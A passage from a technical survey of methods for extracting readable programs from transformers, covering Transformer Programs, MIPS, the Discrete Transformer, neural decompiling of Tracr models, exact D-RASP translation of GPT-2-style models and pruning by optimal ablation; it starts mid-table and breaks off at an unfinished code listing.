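| Check brackets, one type | 99.30 | 99.69 | 99.93 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.09 | 97.98 | 98.14 | 99.35 | 95.75 |

The largest gain that Lai-Dang and colleagues report, on the double histogram, depends on a weak baseline. Their version of the original design scored 66.78%, but both other groups got over 98% with the original design, more than the adaptive design achieved. On ordering by frequency, Lee and colleagues' own version of the adaptive design averaged 65% of tokens correct over five runs, against 82% for the original. This version may differ from the published one in some detail, but the advantage of the adaptive design is at best uncertain. The adaptive design also does worse on larger problems. Its accuracy on reversal dropped from 99.99%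 to 59.35% when the maximum length and the alphabet size both grew to 16.

The last column shows that token accuracy can be misleading. A model that orders tokens by frequency gets five out of six tokens right but only one in six complete answers. Lee and colleagues also tested addition, where a model with 75.12% token accuracy completed only 2.73% of the sums correctly. Better training data later raised this to 76.30%, in a larger model.

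Converting the soft mixtures into discrete choices can lose much of what a model has learned. Partway through one training run on addition, the model with soft mixtures got 90.50% of the sums right, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.16% right. Lowering the temperature to its final value helped only partly, and the run ended at 56.12%. Presumably the soft model had come to depend on the mixtures, so no single option could replace them.

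### What the code makes possible

Lee and colleagues found one histogram program that was correct on its entire test set but returned "six" for an input of seven 4s. They could see from the code that the attention head correctly counted seven occurrences, but the list of possible answers ended at six because no training example had needed a seven. A model with a good program can thus fail on longer inputs because its last step does not extend to larger numbers. The researchers then added training examples with counts of six and seven and trained five new models, which were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven tokens from an alphabet of six. They would have the same problem with eight copies of a token.

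Programs can rarely be checked this thoroughly. Lee and colleagues looked for errors in a double-histogram program using a solver, software that searches for inputs violating a logical specification. The solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of seven tokens. For eight tokens, it had not finished after eight hours, so they ran the program on every input of that length instead. Both checks cover only the lengths tested.

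One can also have a program's code without knowing its algorithm. Lee and colleagues examined two programs for ordering tokens by frequency, each with 96 attention and MLP components and more than 2,000 lines of code. They traced individual wrong answers to their causes, and in the cases they describe, a correct count had shifted the scores in favour of a wrong token, but they did not recover either program's overall method. Friedman and colleagues read a sorting program of about 300 lines and found a collection of rules of thumb, such as one head that attends to a 1 if the position is early and to a 4 if it is late. Such rules may work for eight tokens from a small alphabet, but they aren't an algorithm that could sort 50.

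### Fitting formulas to a network's numbers

Some methods look for formulas in a network's numbers after training. These methods are most natural for recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one token at a time. After each token, the network updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, using the same function at every step. If we find a formula for one update, we have a program for inputs of every length. In running parity, for example, the state could be a single number *s* that is 0 or 1, and the update for a new bit *x* would be *s* + *x* − 2*sx*.

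In 2024, Michaud and colleagues introduced MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which does this automatically. It trains an additional small network to map the hidden states to integers, then uses symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that MIPS perfectly solved 21 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The paper left out tasks whose rules ordinary arithmetic can't express, such as recognising palindromes, so this is not a success rate for the whole MIPS benchmark.

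A transformer has no single update to find a formula for, and its variables overlap in the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed the Discrete Transformer, which builds on Transformer Programs but stores each variable as one ordinary number. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another. The MLPs are made up of tiny networks that usually take two numbers and output one. As in a Transformer Program, all choices start as mixtures and become discrete as the temperature falls.

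For each attention head, the extraction then tests whether the head always looks back the same distance, or always picks the largest or smallest value among the last few positions. For each tiny network, it records inputs and outputs and runs symbolic regression on them. Finally, it starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each variable with its formula until only the input is left.

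One of the tasks is to report whether the current bit *x<sub>t</sub>* differs from the previous one. In the extracted code, a head fetches the previous bit, and a tiny network combines the two bits in a formula full of constants such as 0.41 and 3.57. Multiplied out and rounded, the whole program is

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2\,x_t\,x_{t-1}$$

which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. This is a rule for any position in an input of any length, unlike the list of positions in a Transformer Program. The price is that both the rule for the head and the formula for the MLP are fitted to observed behaviour and may not match the network exactly.

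The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of the 24 whole-number tasks. On the other four, they scored 99% on binary addition, 98% on brackets, 67% on a division task and 2% on a physics task called "magnetic". The errors were small on five more tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average. MIPS cannot handle these five tasks because it needs whole-number states. Zhang and colleagues used exactly 10 tokens for all inputs, so they did not test whether the programs, or the networks, work on longer ones.

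Parity is among the solved tasks, even though it has no C-RASP program, because Zhang and colleagues let the model read its earlier outputs on tasks that require a running state. The model then only has to combine its last answer with the new bit. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues made parity learnable for ordinary transformers in much the same way.

A head that can only copy from one position also cannot average over the whole input at once, as an ordinary head can. It has to collect such information piece by piece, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of layers may then have to grow with the input. They also show that one can allow averaging for a particular task and still extract a program. The Discrete Transformer makes it hard to count over the whole input, which is the operation C-RASP is built on.

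Changing a model's design can even change the algorithm it learns. When the task is to output the larger of the last two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally computes the answer with its MLPs. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, the model learned an attention head that picks the larger number directly. They present this as an advantage because researchers can steer the model towards the kind of solution they prefer. But it also means the program reflects the restrictions as well as the task, so it may not show what ordinary transformers learn.

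### Training a second network to read weights

A translator from weights to code would need no special design and no manual analysis. Training one requires many pairs of weights and matching programs, which Tracr can supply. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated random RASP programs, compiled each with Tracr and kept about 533,000 pairs, with programs of 5 to 12 lines. Their translator is a transformer adapted from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. It receives each weight matrix of the compiled model as one token and writes the program piece by piece.

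Thurnherr and Riesen tested the translator on 1,000 new programs. When it wrote each program on its own, 26% of the results were identical to the original, 73% computed the same function, and 91% compiled. A program can differ from the original and still compute the same function, for example by taking the absolute value of a number that is never negative. When the translator was instead given the correct beginning of the program at every step, the share of identical programs rose to 30%, but only 41% computed the same function. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that a translator that works from its own earlier lines can stay consistent with them, even where they differ from the original.

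The test may have been easier than it sounds, because many of the test programs probably computed the same functions as programs in the translator's training set. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the training set, about 60% gave the same outputs as another program in the set.

This success may not carry over to trained models. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that compiled weights are mostly zeros, while trained weights are dense and have no visible structure. A translator could rely on regularities of the compiler that no trained model has. To make the training examples more realistic, Thurnherr and Riesen propose using compiled models that gradient descent has compressed, but every example would still come from a program. A trained transformer may not implement any short program, and a translator trained only on these examples would produce code anyway, because it had no chance to learn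 to recognise this case.

Another obstacle is that the best translator had about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it translated. Thurnherr and Riesen also say that a person may still need some minutes to work out what one of the short programs does.

### Starting from an ordinary transformer

Huang and colleagues put no constraints on training. They take a GPT-2-style model that has already learned its task, rewrite it as a D-RASP program, and remove the parts that have little effect on its output. The rewriting is exact only if layer normalisation can be replaced by a fixed linear map, and before pruning, the program's size grows exponentially with the number of layers. If the pruning works, the method produces a readable program from a model that was not trained to be readable.

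A Transformer Program can't test the implementation claim, because it runs a program by construction. It would still do so if it failed on every long input, so the program's existence can't help explain why ordinary transformers succeed. Constrained models can show that gradient descent can find a certain algorithm, such as an induction head, in a particular design. But the results on reversal and on the larger of two numbers give reasons to expect it to find different algorithms without the constraints. Friedman and colleagues state that their goal is to design a more interpretable transformer, not to extract rules from an existing network.

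Researchers can also start with a program they have in mind, instead of extracting one, and look inside an ordinary model for the intermediate values that the program computes. This gives equally direct evidence about standard training, but it can only confirm or reject programs that somebody has thought of.

Circuit discovery, an established family of methods, also starts from ordinary models and identifies the components and connections that a model needs for a certain behaviour. However, Huang and colleagues note that the resulting circuit is usually tied to inputs of a specific length and form. A circuit for strings of 10 tokens may show that a certain head at position 10 needs information from position 4, but not what the head would need at position 100. A D-RASP program defines the operation once for all positions, so one can examine what it does on inputs longer than any in training.

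An ordinary model lacks the guarantees of a constrained one. There may be no short program to find. Pruning can also remove something that matters only on rare inputs, so researchers have to measure how well the program agrees with the model.

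## Rewriting a trained transformer exactly as a program

Huang and colleagues first rewrite the whole trained model, with all its weights, as a D-RASP program. This step uses only algebra and requires no judgement about which parts of the model matter. Most of the program's variables have a known meaning, unlike the individual numbers in a residual stream.

### The D-RASP language

A D-RASP variable holds a list of numbers for every position of the input. Each program starts with two variables. `token` has one entry for each symbol in the alphabet, and `pos` has one entry for each position up to *T*, the longest context the model accepts. Both are one-hot, so at every position one entry is 1 and the others are 0. With the alphabet a, b, n, the third position of "banana" has `token` = (0, 0, 1) and `pos` = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, …).

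The program builds all other variables with a few operations. `select` scores pairs of positions. It takes a query variable *q*, a key variable *k* and a matrix *A*, and computes

$$s(i,j) = q(i)^\top A\, k(j)$$

If both variables are one-hot, this multiplication looks up one number in *A*. For example, if *q* and *k* are both `token`, position *i* holds an "n" and position *j* holds an "a", the score is the entry of *A* in row "n" and column "a". `select` also has a key-only form, which scores each position by its key alone.

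`aggregate` adds up the scores from one or more `select` lines, applies softmax, and uses the resulting weights to average a variable *w* over the current and earlier positions. With *s*(*i*, *j*) now standing for the summed score:

$$v(i) = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{e^{s(i,j)}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s(i,k)}}\; w(j)$$

With no `select` line, all scores are zero and the result is a plain average. At the last position of "banana", the average of `token` is (3/6, 1/6, 2/6), the shares of a, b and n.

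An elementwise operation applies a function *f* to the values of one or more variables at the same position:

$$v(i) = f\big(v_1(i), \dots, v_m(i)\big)$$

*f* can be any function. Finally, `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix with one row per token, *p*(*i*) = *A v*(*i*), which gives every token a score. The program adds up the results of all its `project` lines and normally applies softmax to the total to get a prediction. For the formal languages, where several next tokens may be correct, it instead uses a sigmoid, which gives each token its own probability of being allowed.

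D-RASP keeps softmax because trained attention heads produce graded weights. For example, a head might give one position a weight of 0.79 and two others 0.11 each. In RASP, three selected positions would get a third each, and C-RASP also counts every position equally. A translation into either language would have to round the weights before anyone knew whether the differences mattered. With softmax, the translation can be exact, and researchers can test each later simplification against the model. The disadvantage is that a D-RASP `select` may contain a matrix of arbitrary numbers that someone still has to interpret, whereas a RASP condition such as "key equals query" is clear as written.

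### From attention scores to lookup tables

Let *E* be the matrix whose columns are the token embeddings, and *P* the matrix whose columns are the position embeddings. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so the vector at position *i* before the first layer is

$$y_i = E\,\text{token}(i) + P\,\text{pos}(i)$$

An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying the query *Q y<sub>i</sub>* with the key *K y<sub>j</sub>*. Since each *y* is a sum of two terms, the score is a sum of four products:

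$$\begin{aligned} a_{ij} ={}& \text{token}(i)^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\,\text{token}(j) + \text{token}(i)^\top (E^\top Q^\top K P)\,\text{pos}(j) \\ &+ \text{pos}(i)^\top (P^\top Q^\top K E)\,\text{token}(j) + \text{pos}(i)^\top (P^\top Q^\top K P)\,\text{pos}(j) \end{aligned}$$

Each product is a `select` line, with the bracketed part as its matrix. The product with `token` on both sides depends only on the tokens at the two positions, and the one with `pos` on both sides depends only on the positions themselves. The mixed products depend on the token at one position and the location of the other.

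The size of the table *E*<sup>⊤</sup>*Q*<sup>⊤</sup>*KE* doesn't depend on the model's width, which is the number of entries in its residual stream. *E* has one row for each of these entries, but the multiplication sums over them and leaves one row and one column per token. For an alphabet of three letters, the table has nine entries whether the model is 16 or 256 numbers wide. Each entry also has a direct meaning, unlike the individual numbers in a query vector. A 5 in row "n" and column "a" means that a position holding "n" adds 5 to its score for every position holding "a".

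The head's output splits in a similar way. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the value matrix *V* is the same at every position, so it can move outside the average:

$$\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} V y_j = V E\, a_1(i) + V P\, a_2(i), \qquad a_1(i) = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\,\text{token}(j), \quad a_2(i) = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\,\text{pos}(j)$$

Here *a*<sub>1</sub> records how much of the head's attention fell on each token, and *a*<sub>2</sub> records how much fell on each position. The program stores only these two variables. When a later line uses *a*<sub>1</sub> or *a*<sub>2</sub>, the matrices *VE* and *VP* merge into that line's own matrix.

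An MLP is not linear, so this algebra can't decompose it. Instead, the program uses an elementwise operation that rebuilds the MLP's usual input from all the variables available so far, applies the MLP, and stores the output as a new variable *m*, whose dimension equals the model's width.

### The program for one layer and one head

The full translation of a transformer with one layer and one attention head has 13 lines. Each line's comment gives its matrix or purpose. *U* is the model's final matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits.

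```
 1. s1 = select(q=token, k=token)              # EᵀQᵀKE
 2. s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)                # EᵀQᵀKP
 3. s3 = select(q=pos, k=token)                # PᵀQᵀKE
 4. s4 = select(q=pos, k=pos)                  # PᵀQᵀKP
 5. a1 = aggregate(v=token, s=s1+s2+s3+s4)     # attention on each token
 6. a2 = aggregate(v=pos, s=s1+s2+s3+s4)       # attention on each position
 7. m  = element_wise_op(token, pos, a1, a2)   # the MLP
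 8. logits1 = project(token)                   # UE
 9. logits2 = project(pos)                     # UP
10. logits3 = project(a1)                      # UVE
11. logits4 = project(a2)                      # UVP
12. logits5 = project(m)                       # U
13. prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2+logits3+logits4+logits5)
```

Each `project` line scores the next token from different information. Line 8 uses only the current token, line 9 only the position, and line 10 the tokens that the head attended to. Lines 5, 10 and 13 would be enough to find the most frequent letter. With even attention, `a1` holds the share of each letter, and a matrix with large entries on its diagonal gives the letter with the largest share the highest logit. The translation includes the other ten lines because it represents every weight in the model, useful or not.

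The listing omits biases, the constants that a GPT-2 model adds to its queries, keys and values, but the implementation includes them. A constant in the keys adds the same amount to all scores for a given query, so softmax cancels it. A constant in the queries produces a score that depends only on the key, which is why D-RASP needs the key-only form of `select`.

### One variable for each path

After the first layer of this model, the residual stream is a sum of five terms, each a fixed matrix times one of the variables `token`, `pos`, `a1`, `a2` and `m`. A head in a second layer multiplies two sums of five terms, which gives 25 `select` lines. It also averages each of the five variables, producing five new variables.

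One of the new variables is the average of `a1`. Its entries still correspond to tokens, because averaging lists with one entry per token gives another list with one entry per token. It represents information that started as a token and passed through the head in layer 1, then the head in layer 2. Its matrix in the sum is *V*<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub>*E*, the token embeddings followed by the value matrices of the two heads.

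In general, the program has one variable for every such path. A path starts at `token`, at `pos` or at the output of an MLP, and then passes through any number of heads, with at most one in each layer. Let *C<sub>v</sub>* be the product of the value matrices along the path of variable *v*, multiplied by *E* if the path starts at `token` and by *P* if it starts at `pos`. The residual stream after layer *l* is then

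$$y_i^{(l)} = \sum_{v} C_v\, v(i)$$

where the sum runs over all variables that exist by that layer. Huang and colleagues prove this by induction. Before the first layer, the only variables are `token` and `pos`, and the equation is just the sum of the two embeddings. Now suppose that it holds after some layer, and consider the next one:

1. For each pair of variables *q* and *k*, the program has a `select` line with the matrix *C<sub>q</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*Q*<sup>⊤</sup>*K C<sub>k</sub>*. These scores add up to the head's true score, so the softmax weights are those of the model.
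2. The `aggregate` lines average every variable with these weights. Multiplied by their matrices, the averages add up to the head's true output.
3. The MLP gets the same input as in the model and therefore returns the same output, which joins the sum as a new variable.

The equation therefore holds after the next layer and, by induction, after the last. A `project` line with the matrix *UC<sub>v</sub>* for each variable then reproduces the model's logits. The theorem is that every GPT-2-style transformer whose layer normalisation can be replaced exactly by a linear map has a D-RASP program with the same input-output behaviour, and that we can compute this program directly from the weights.

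Every model of this kind can be translated into a program, even one that has memorised its training data, so the translation alone is no evidence that a model has learned a simple algorithm. Whether it has depends on how much of the program can be removed without changing the model's answers.

The number of lines in the program depends on the model's number of layers and heads but not on its width. Earlier translations from transformers into logic usually produce one formula for each number in the residual stream, and most of these numbers mean nothing by themselves. Independence from width is useful because researchers often make a model wider than its task requires so that it trains more easily. Huang and colleagues extracted programs of the same form from a model 256 numbers wide that finds the most frequent letter and a model 16 numbers wide that finds the most frequent bit. When a program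 is compiled into a transformer, however, the width does depend on the program's size. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, compile counting programs into transformers and reserve two numbers in the residual stream for each value that the program computes, one the negative of the other. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) therefore puts the width at about twice the number of variables in the C-RASP program, and notes that a more compact encoding might need less.

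Variables that come from MLPs can still have the model's full width. If an MLP's output goes straight to a `project` line, the MLP's function can include the final matrix and return one number per token. But if the output passes through an attention head into another MLP, the variable between them keeps the model's width, and its entries have no obvious meaning. Huang and colleagues found no such case among the programs they extracted.

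Variables based on `pos` have a different limitation. For a head that looks one position back, the translation contains a table with a separate entry for each position up to *T*, much like the lists in the Transformer Programs of Friedman and colleagues. The translation covers longer inputs only if someone replaces the table with the rule "look one position back".

### The linear layer-norm assumption

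The derivation so far has ignored layer normalisation. For a vector *x* with mean *x̄* and variance *σ*²(*x*), the linear layer-norm assumption allows the replacement

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

where *γ* and *β* are the constants from training, *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and *γ′* is a new constant. Subtracting the mean is already a linear operation, so only the division has to be replaced. A model satisfies the assumption if some fixed *γ′* for each layer normalisation leaves its outputs practically unchanged.

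If so, each layer normalisation amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix *L* and adding *β*. The matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* can absorb *L*, becoming *QL*, *KL* and *VL*, as can the MLPs and the final matrix. The derivation then proceeds as before. The theorem requires this replacement to be exact. We can't expect that of an ordinary trained model, so in practice the translation is only as accurate as the replacement.

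Huang and colleagues base the assumption on *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). In that paper, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues removed the division from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation with its average in one layer normalisation at a time, and trained the model further after each replacement so that it could adapt. They then measured cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of prediction error, on a large collection of texts from which they had removed sequences with unfamiliar tokens. The loss was between 0.03 and 0.10 higher than for the best model that still had layer normalisation. For the largest model, it was 2.40 instead of 2.37.

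These results show that further training can make a language model satisfy the assumption, but not that models satisfy it without such training. When Baroni and colleagues removed all the divisions at once, the models stopped working and could not be recovered. Removing them gradually also changed how the models work internally. In the original models, the vector at the first position grows to almost ten times the length of the others, but after the gradual removal it no longer does.

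They also measured how much the division matters in an unmodified model, GPT-2 Small. They estimated each attention head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token in two ways: by removing the head's output and recomputing the normalisation, and by keeping the original divisor. On average, the two estimates differed by 49% of the size of the true effect.

Huang and colleagues fit only the constants *γ′* and leave the original weights unchanged, rather than training the models further to satisfy the assumption. The GPT-2 results therefore don't show that the assumption holds for Huang and colleagues' models. Each model has to be tested, and most of those that generalise to longer inputs pass.

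### How long the full program is

Huang and colleagues give a rule for counting the program's lines before pruning. For the figures they report, they assume that each MLP has been split into separate functions of one variable, which are easier to interpret than one function of many variables. A layer with *H* heads that starts with *n* variables adds *Hn*² `select` lines and *Hn* `aggregate` lines, which brings the number of variables to *n*(*H* + 1). Each variable then gets its own elementwise operation, which doubles the number of variables. The program ends with one `project` line per variable, one line for constant terms and one for the prediction.

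With four heads per layer, the rule gives these numbers:

| Layer | Variables before | `select` lines | `aggregate` lines | Elementwise lines | Variables after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

A one-layer model therefore has 16 + 8 + 10 lines for its layer, 20 `project` lines and the two final lines, 56 in total. A four-layer model has 16,181,614 lines for its layers, 20,000 `project` lines and the two final lines, 16,201,616 in total. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by 10 and the number of `select` lines by 100, so the program grows exponentially with depth. More than 99% of the lines in the four-layer program are `select` lines.

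These sizes are for an approximate translation, in which the MLPs are split. A nonlinear function of a sum is not generally a sum of functions of the separate terms, so Huang and colleagues have to fit the new functions to the model's outputs. If the MLPs stay whole, as in the theorem, the translation is exact, and the same rule gives 38 lines for one layer and 331,700 for four, which is also too many for anyone to read. (For one layer and one head it gives 14, because it includes the line for constants that the 13-line listing leaves out.)

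### How D-RASP relates to C-RASP

Unrestricted D-RASP is as unsuitable for predicting length generalisation as full RASP, because an elementwise operation can be any function. For example, a four-line program can compute parity, on which transformers fail to generalise. It averages `token` over the whole input, which begins with a start marker. Because the marker appears once, dividing the share of 1s by the share of the marker gives the number of 1s. An elementwise operation checks whether this number is even, and two more lines turn the result into a prediction. The program is correct at every length if its numbers have unlimited precision. Having few lines is therefore weak evidence that a program is simple, unless we also know what its elementwise operations do.

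Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted version of D-RASP defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP. A function here assigns a predicted next token to each position of a string. The restrictions are:

- The program rounds the result of every `aggregate` and every elementwise operation down to a fixed number of binary digits.
- It does not use `pos`.
- Every entry in the matrices of `select` and `project` is either −∞ or the logarithm of a positive fraction.

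To translate such a program into C-RASP, Huang and colleagues use the fact that rounding leaves only finitely many possible values for each entry of a variable. C-RASP can have a separate true-or-false line for each of these values, and each elementwise operation becomes a finite list of cases. An `aggregate` is a ratio of weighted counts. If the weights are fractions, C-RASP can check whether the ratio reaches a given value by comparing whole-number multiples of counts. The condition on logarithms is there to ensure this, since softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, and *e* to the power of log 2 is 2. (This works for one-hot variables. An entry of one half in a variable could turn the weight 2 into √2, which is not a fraction, so the condition may have to be slightly stricter than the theorem states.)

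In the opposite direction, a comparison of counts becomes an average. To check whether a string has at least as many a's as b's, an elementwise operation assigns +1 to each "a" and −1 to each "b", and an `aggregate` with equal weights averages them. The average is zero or more exactly when the comparison holds. With 50 a's and 51 b's, it is −1/101. If the program could store only multiples of 1/32, rounding to the nearest one would give 0 and therefore the wrong answer, while rounding down would give −1/32, which is still negative. Ordinary computer arithmetic usually rounds to the nearest number, so the equivalence is an idealisation in this respect.

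It also matters that the program rounds only the result of an average, not the weights. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, point out that a head that spreads its attention evenly over *n* positions gives each a weight of 1/*n*. If these weights were rounded, they would all become zero once the input was long enough. They therefore round only the final result, and prove that such transformers, without position embeddings, recognise exactly the languages that C-RASP can define. The number of layers in the transformer equals how deeply the C-RASP program nests its counting.

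The theorem excludes `pos` because `pos` has only *T* entries, so a program that uses it cannot run on inputs of unlimited length. The theorem therefore does not cover some important programs, such as copying with an induction head, which depends on the token at the previous position. Huang and colleagues observe that many of the positional operations they extracted resemble those in the extended version of C-RASP, which can refer to a position a fixed distance back or check a position's remainder after division by a fixed number. They do not prove an equivalence for programs that use `pos`.

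The theorem is also about which functions the two languages can express, not how long the programs are. One D-RASP line may need many C-RASP lines, because the translation has a line for every possible value of every entry. A short D-RASP program therefore does not guarantee a short C-RASP one, and the bounded parity task of Zetzsche and colleagues suggests that length generalisation depends on how short the C-RASP program is.

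## Cutting the program down by causal intervention

The full translation has a line for everything the model could compute, but many of these lines may have no effect on its answers. The size of the weights doesn't show which lines matter, because later operations may ignore or cancel a large contribution. Huang and colleagues therefore intervene on the running model by cutting a signal off from the component that receives it. If the model still gives the same answers, they delete the corresponding lines from the program.

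### What to put in place of a removed signal

A component can't run with one of its input signals missing, so ablation replaces the signal with a value, usually a constant, that carries no information about the model's current input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can change the model's answers: deletion, where the model loses the information in the signal, and spoofing, where the replacement introduces false information.

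Suppose that a model has to answer "yes" to one input and "no" to another, and that it can tell them apart only by a certain signal. Without the signal, it should give each answer a probability of one half. But if we insert the signal from the other input, the model will be certain of the wrong answer. Li and Janson measure the damage by the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities *p* and the altered model's probabilities *q*, summed over the possible answers *t*:

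$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. In the example, it is log 2 (about 0.69) when the signal is missing and infinite when the wrong signal replaces it. The infinite value greatly exaggerates how much the model needs the information.

Researchers have used several kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | Advantage | Drawback |
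|---|---|---|
| Zero | needs no data; suits models trained with parts randomly switched off | in other models, later components may never receive a zero in normal use |
| The signal's mean over many inputs | the best constant if later steps are linear and the error is a squared difference | later steps are usually not linear |
| The signal from another random input | a value that the model really produces | points to the wrong input |
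| The signal from a matched input that differs only in the relevant detail | conflicts less with the model's other signals | needs matched inputs designed by hand for each task; still carries some information about the input |
| A learned constant | least damage of any replacement that carries no information about the input | needs training; may bring out a mechanism that the model did not use |

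The learned constant is Li and Janson's own proposal, which they call optimal ablation. It uses the constant *a* that keeps the altered model *M<sub>a</sub>* as close as possible to the original model *M*, averaged over inputs *x*:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_a(x)\big)$$

No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better than the best constant, because a random replacement does only as well as its possible values do on average.

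Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as swapping in a signal from another random input, and 11% as much as zero ablation. All four methods remove the same information, so the extra damage from the other three must come from spoofing. In pruning, spoofing makes dispensable parts look essential, so the program stays longer than necessary.

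A learned constant can also make the test too lenient. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant may activate a mechanism that the model did not previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping unused mechanisms. Their argument is weaker for a task such as finding the most frequent letter, which even a small network could solve in several ways at once. Pruning can show that the remaining lines are enough to reproduce the model's answers, but not that the deleted lines played no part in the original computation.

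### Learning which connections to keep

With *n* connections there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible sets to keep, too many to try. Testing the connections one at a time is also awkward, because the best constants depend on which other connections remain. Li and Janson instead learn the constants and the choice of connections together by gradient descent. Each connection has a gate *α* between 0 and 1, which mixes the real signal *A*(*x*) with the constant:

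$$\alpha\,A(x) + (1-\alpha)\,a$$

When *α* is 1, the connection is intact, and when it is 0, the constant replaces what the connection carries. Training adjusts a probability *θ* that the connection belongs in the final program, and draws *α* at random according to *θ*. If training adjusted *α* directly, many gates could end up between 0 and 1, leaving it unclear whether to keep their connections.

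Most draws are exactly 0 or 1, so the network is trained mostly with connections fully open or fully cut. The others are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They show how the divergence changes as a connection gets weaker, and gradient descent uses this to raise or lower *θ*. In Li and Janson's scheme, the share of in-between draws is *θ*(1 − *θ*). At *θ* = 0.5, a quarter of the draws are in between, and the rest are split equally between exactly 0 and exactly 1. At *θ* = 0.95, about 5% are in between, 93% are 1 and 3% are 0.

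Huang and colleagues adopt this method and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\alpha}\, D_{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_{a,\alpha}(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{e} \theta_e$$

where *M<sub>a,α</sub>* is the model with its gates and constants. The first term is the divergence from the original model. The second is the expected number of connections kept, because each connection *e* survives with probability *θ<sub>e</sub>*. A larger *λ* gives a smaller program that may agree less well with the model.

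The first term compares the pruned model with the original model rather than with the correct answers. It therefore penalises a program that corrects the model's mistakes, which is right if the aim is to explain this particular model. Li and Janson point out that selecting for correct answers could produce a part that outperforms the whole model by leaving out something the model really does.

Huang and colleagues use the same replacement constant at every position of the input. A separate constant for each position could carry information about position, so the program might depend on position through a signal that the intervention was supposed to remove. They present this as a change to the method, but Li and Janson already did it when searching for circuits.

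### Three stages, from coarse to fine

Giving every line its own gate would be impractical, because the full program for a four-layer model with four heads per layer has more than 16 million `select` lines, each of which computes a score for every pair of positions. Huang and colleagues therefore first prune connections that each stand for many lines, then write out finer detail only for the connections that remain.

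**Stage 1** deals with connections between components. The senders are the token and position embeddings, the attention heads and the MLPs. The receivers are the MLPs, the final matrix that produces the logits, and each head's query, key and value, counted separately. Every sender connects to every later receiver, which gives 532 connections for the four-layer model and 37 for a one-layer model with four heads.

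Cutting one connection deletes every line that depends on it. In the last layer of the four-layer model, for example, each head's query and key each have 17 possible inputs. With four heads, 136 gates, one per connection, control all 16,000,000 `select` lines of that layer. If pruning removes every connection to a head's key, the head's scores no longer differ between positions, and all its `select` lines disappear.

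This stage also removes the division from layer normalisation by replacing the variance of each receiver's input with a learned number, which is trained together with the gates and constants. The procedure stops if no run reaches a match accuracy of 0.7. Huang and colleagues also try negative values of *λ*, which favour keeping connections, so excessive pruning is unlikely to explain these failures.

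**Stage 2: paths.** A connection from an attention head can carry several variables, because the head may average tokens, positions and the outputs of earlier components. The second stage gives each path its own gate. Suppose that only one second-layer head still connects to the output, and that its value receives signals from a first-layer head and a first-layer MLP. If the first-layer head averages only tokens, the single connection to the output becomes two:

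- token → first-layer head → second-layer head
- first-layer MLP → second-layer head

The procedure separates the paths by running the second-layer head once for each input to its value, using the same attention weights each time. The outputs add up to the head's normal output only because the first stage has made layer normalisation linear. Each receiver also gets a learned constant, which combines the biases and the replacements for everything the first stage removed.

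This stage also splits MLPs where possible. If the MLP in the example receives the current token and the first-layer head's average, Huang and colleagues try to replace it with two new MLPs, one for each input, and add their outputs. The connection from the MLP then also becomes two paths. A split fails when the answer depends on a combination of inputs. For instance, an output that is 1 when the current token is "b" and the previous one is "a", and 0 otherwise, cannot be written as a function of the current token plus a function of the previous token. Such cases seem to be uncommon, since 88% of the MLP operations in the published programs have a single input path.

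**Stage 3: products of queries and keys.** The procedure writes out the individual `select` lines only at this stage. If two paths still lead to a head's query and three to its key, there are six products, each with its own gate. The procedure replaces a removed product with zero, because softmax cancels the effect of a constant key, and a key-only `select` line can represent the effect of a constant query. Each path to the key therefore also gets a key-only line, with its own gate and a learned constant in place of the query. The rest of the program stays as it was after stage 2.

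In this order, the number of products depends on how many paths remain, not on how many the full model has. However, later stages can't restore a connection that stage 1 has cut, so the procedure finds a small program but not necessarily the smallest one.

### The same three lines from two very different models

Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer and a four-layer model to find the most frequent token, both with four heads per layer. The full programs have 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduces both to equivalent programs of three lines:

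```
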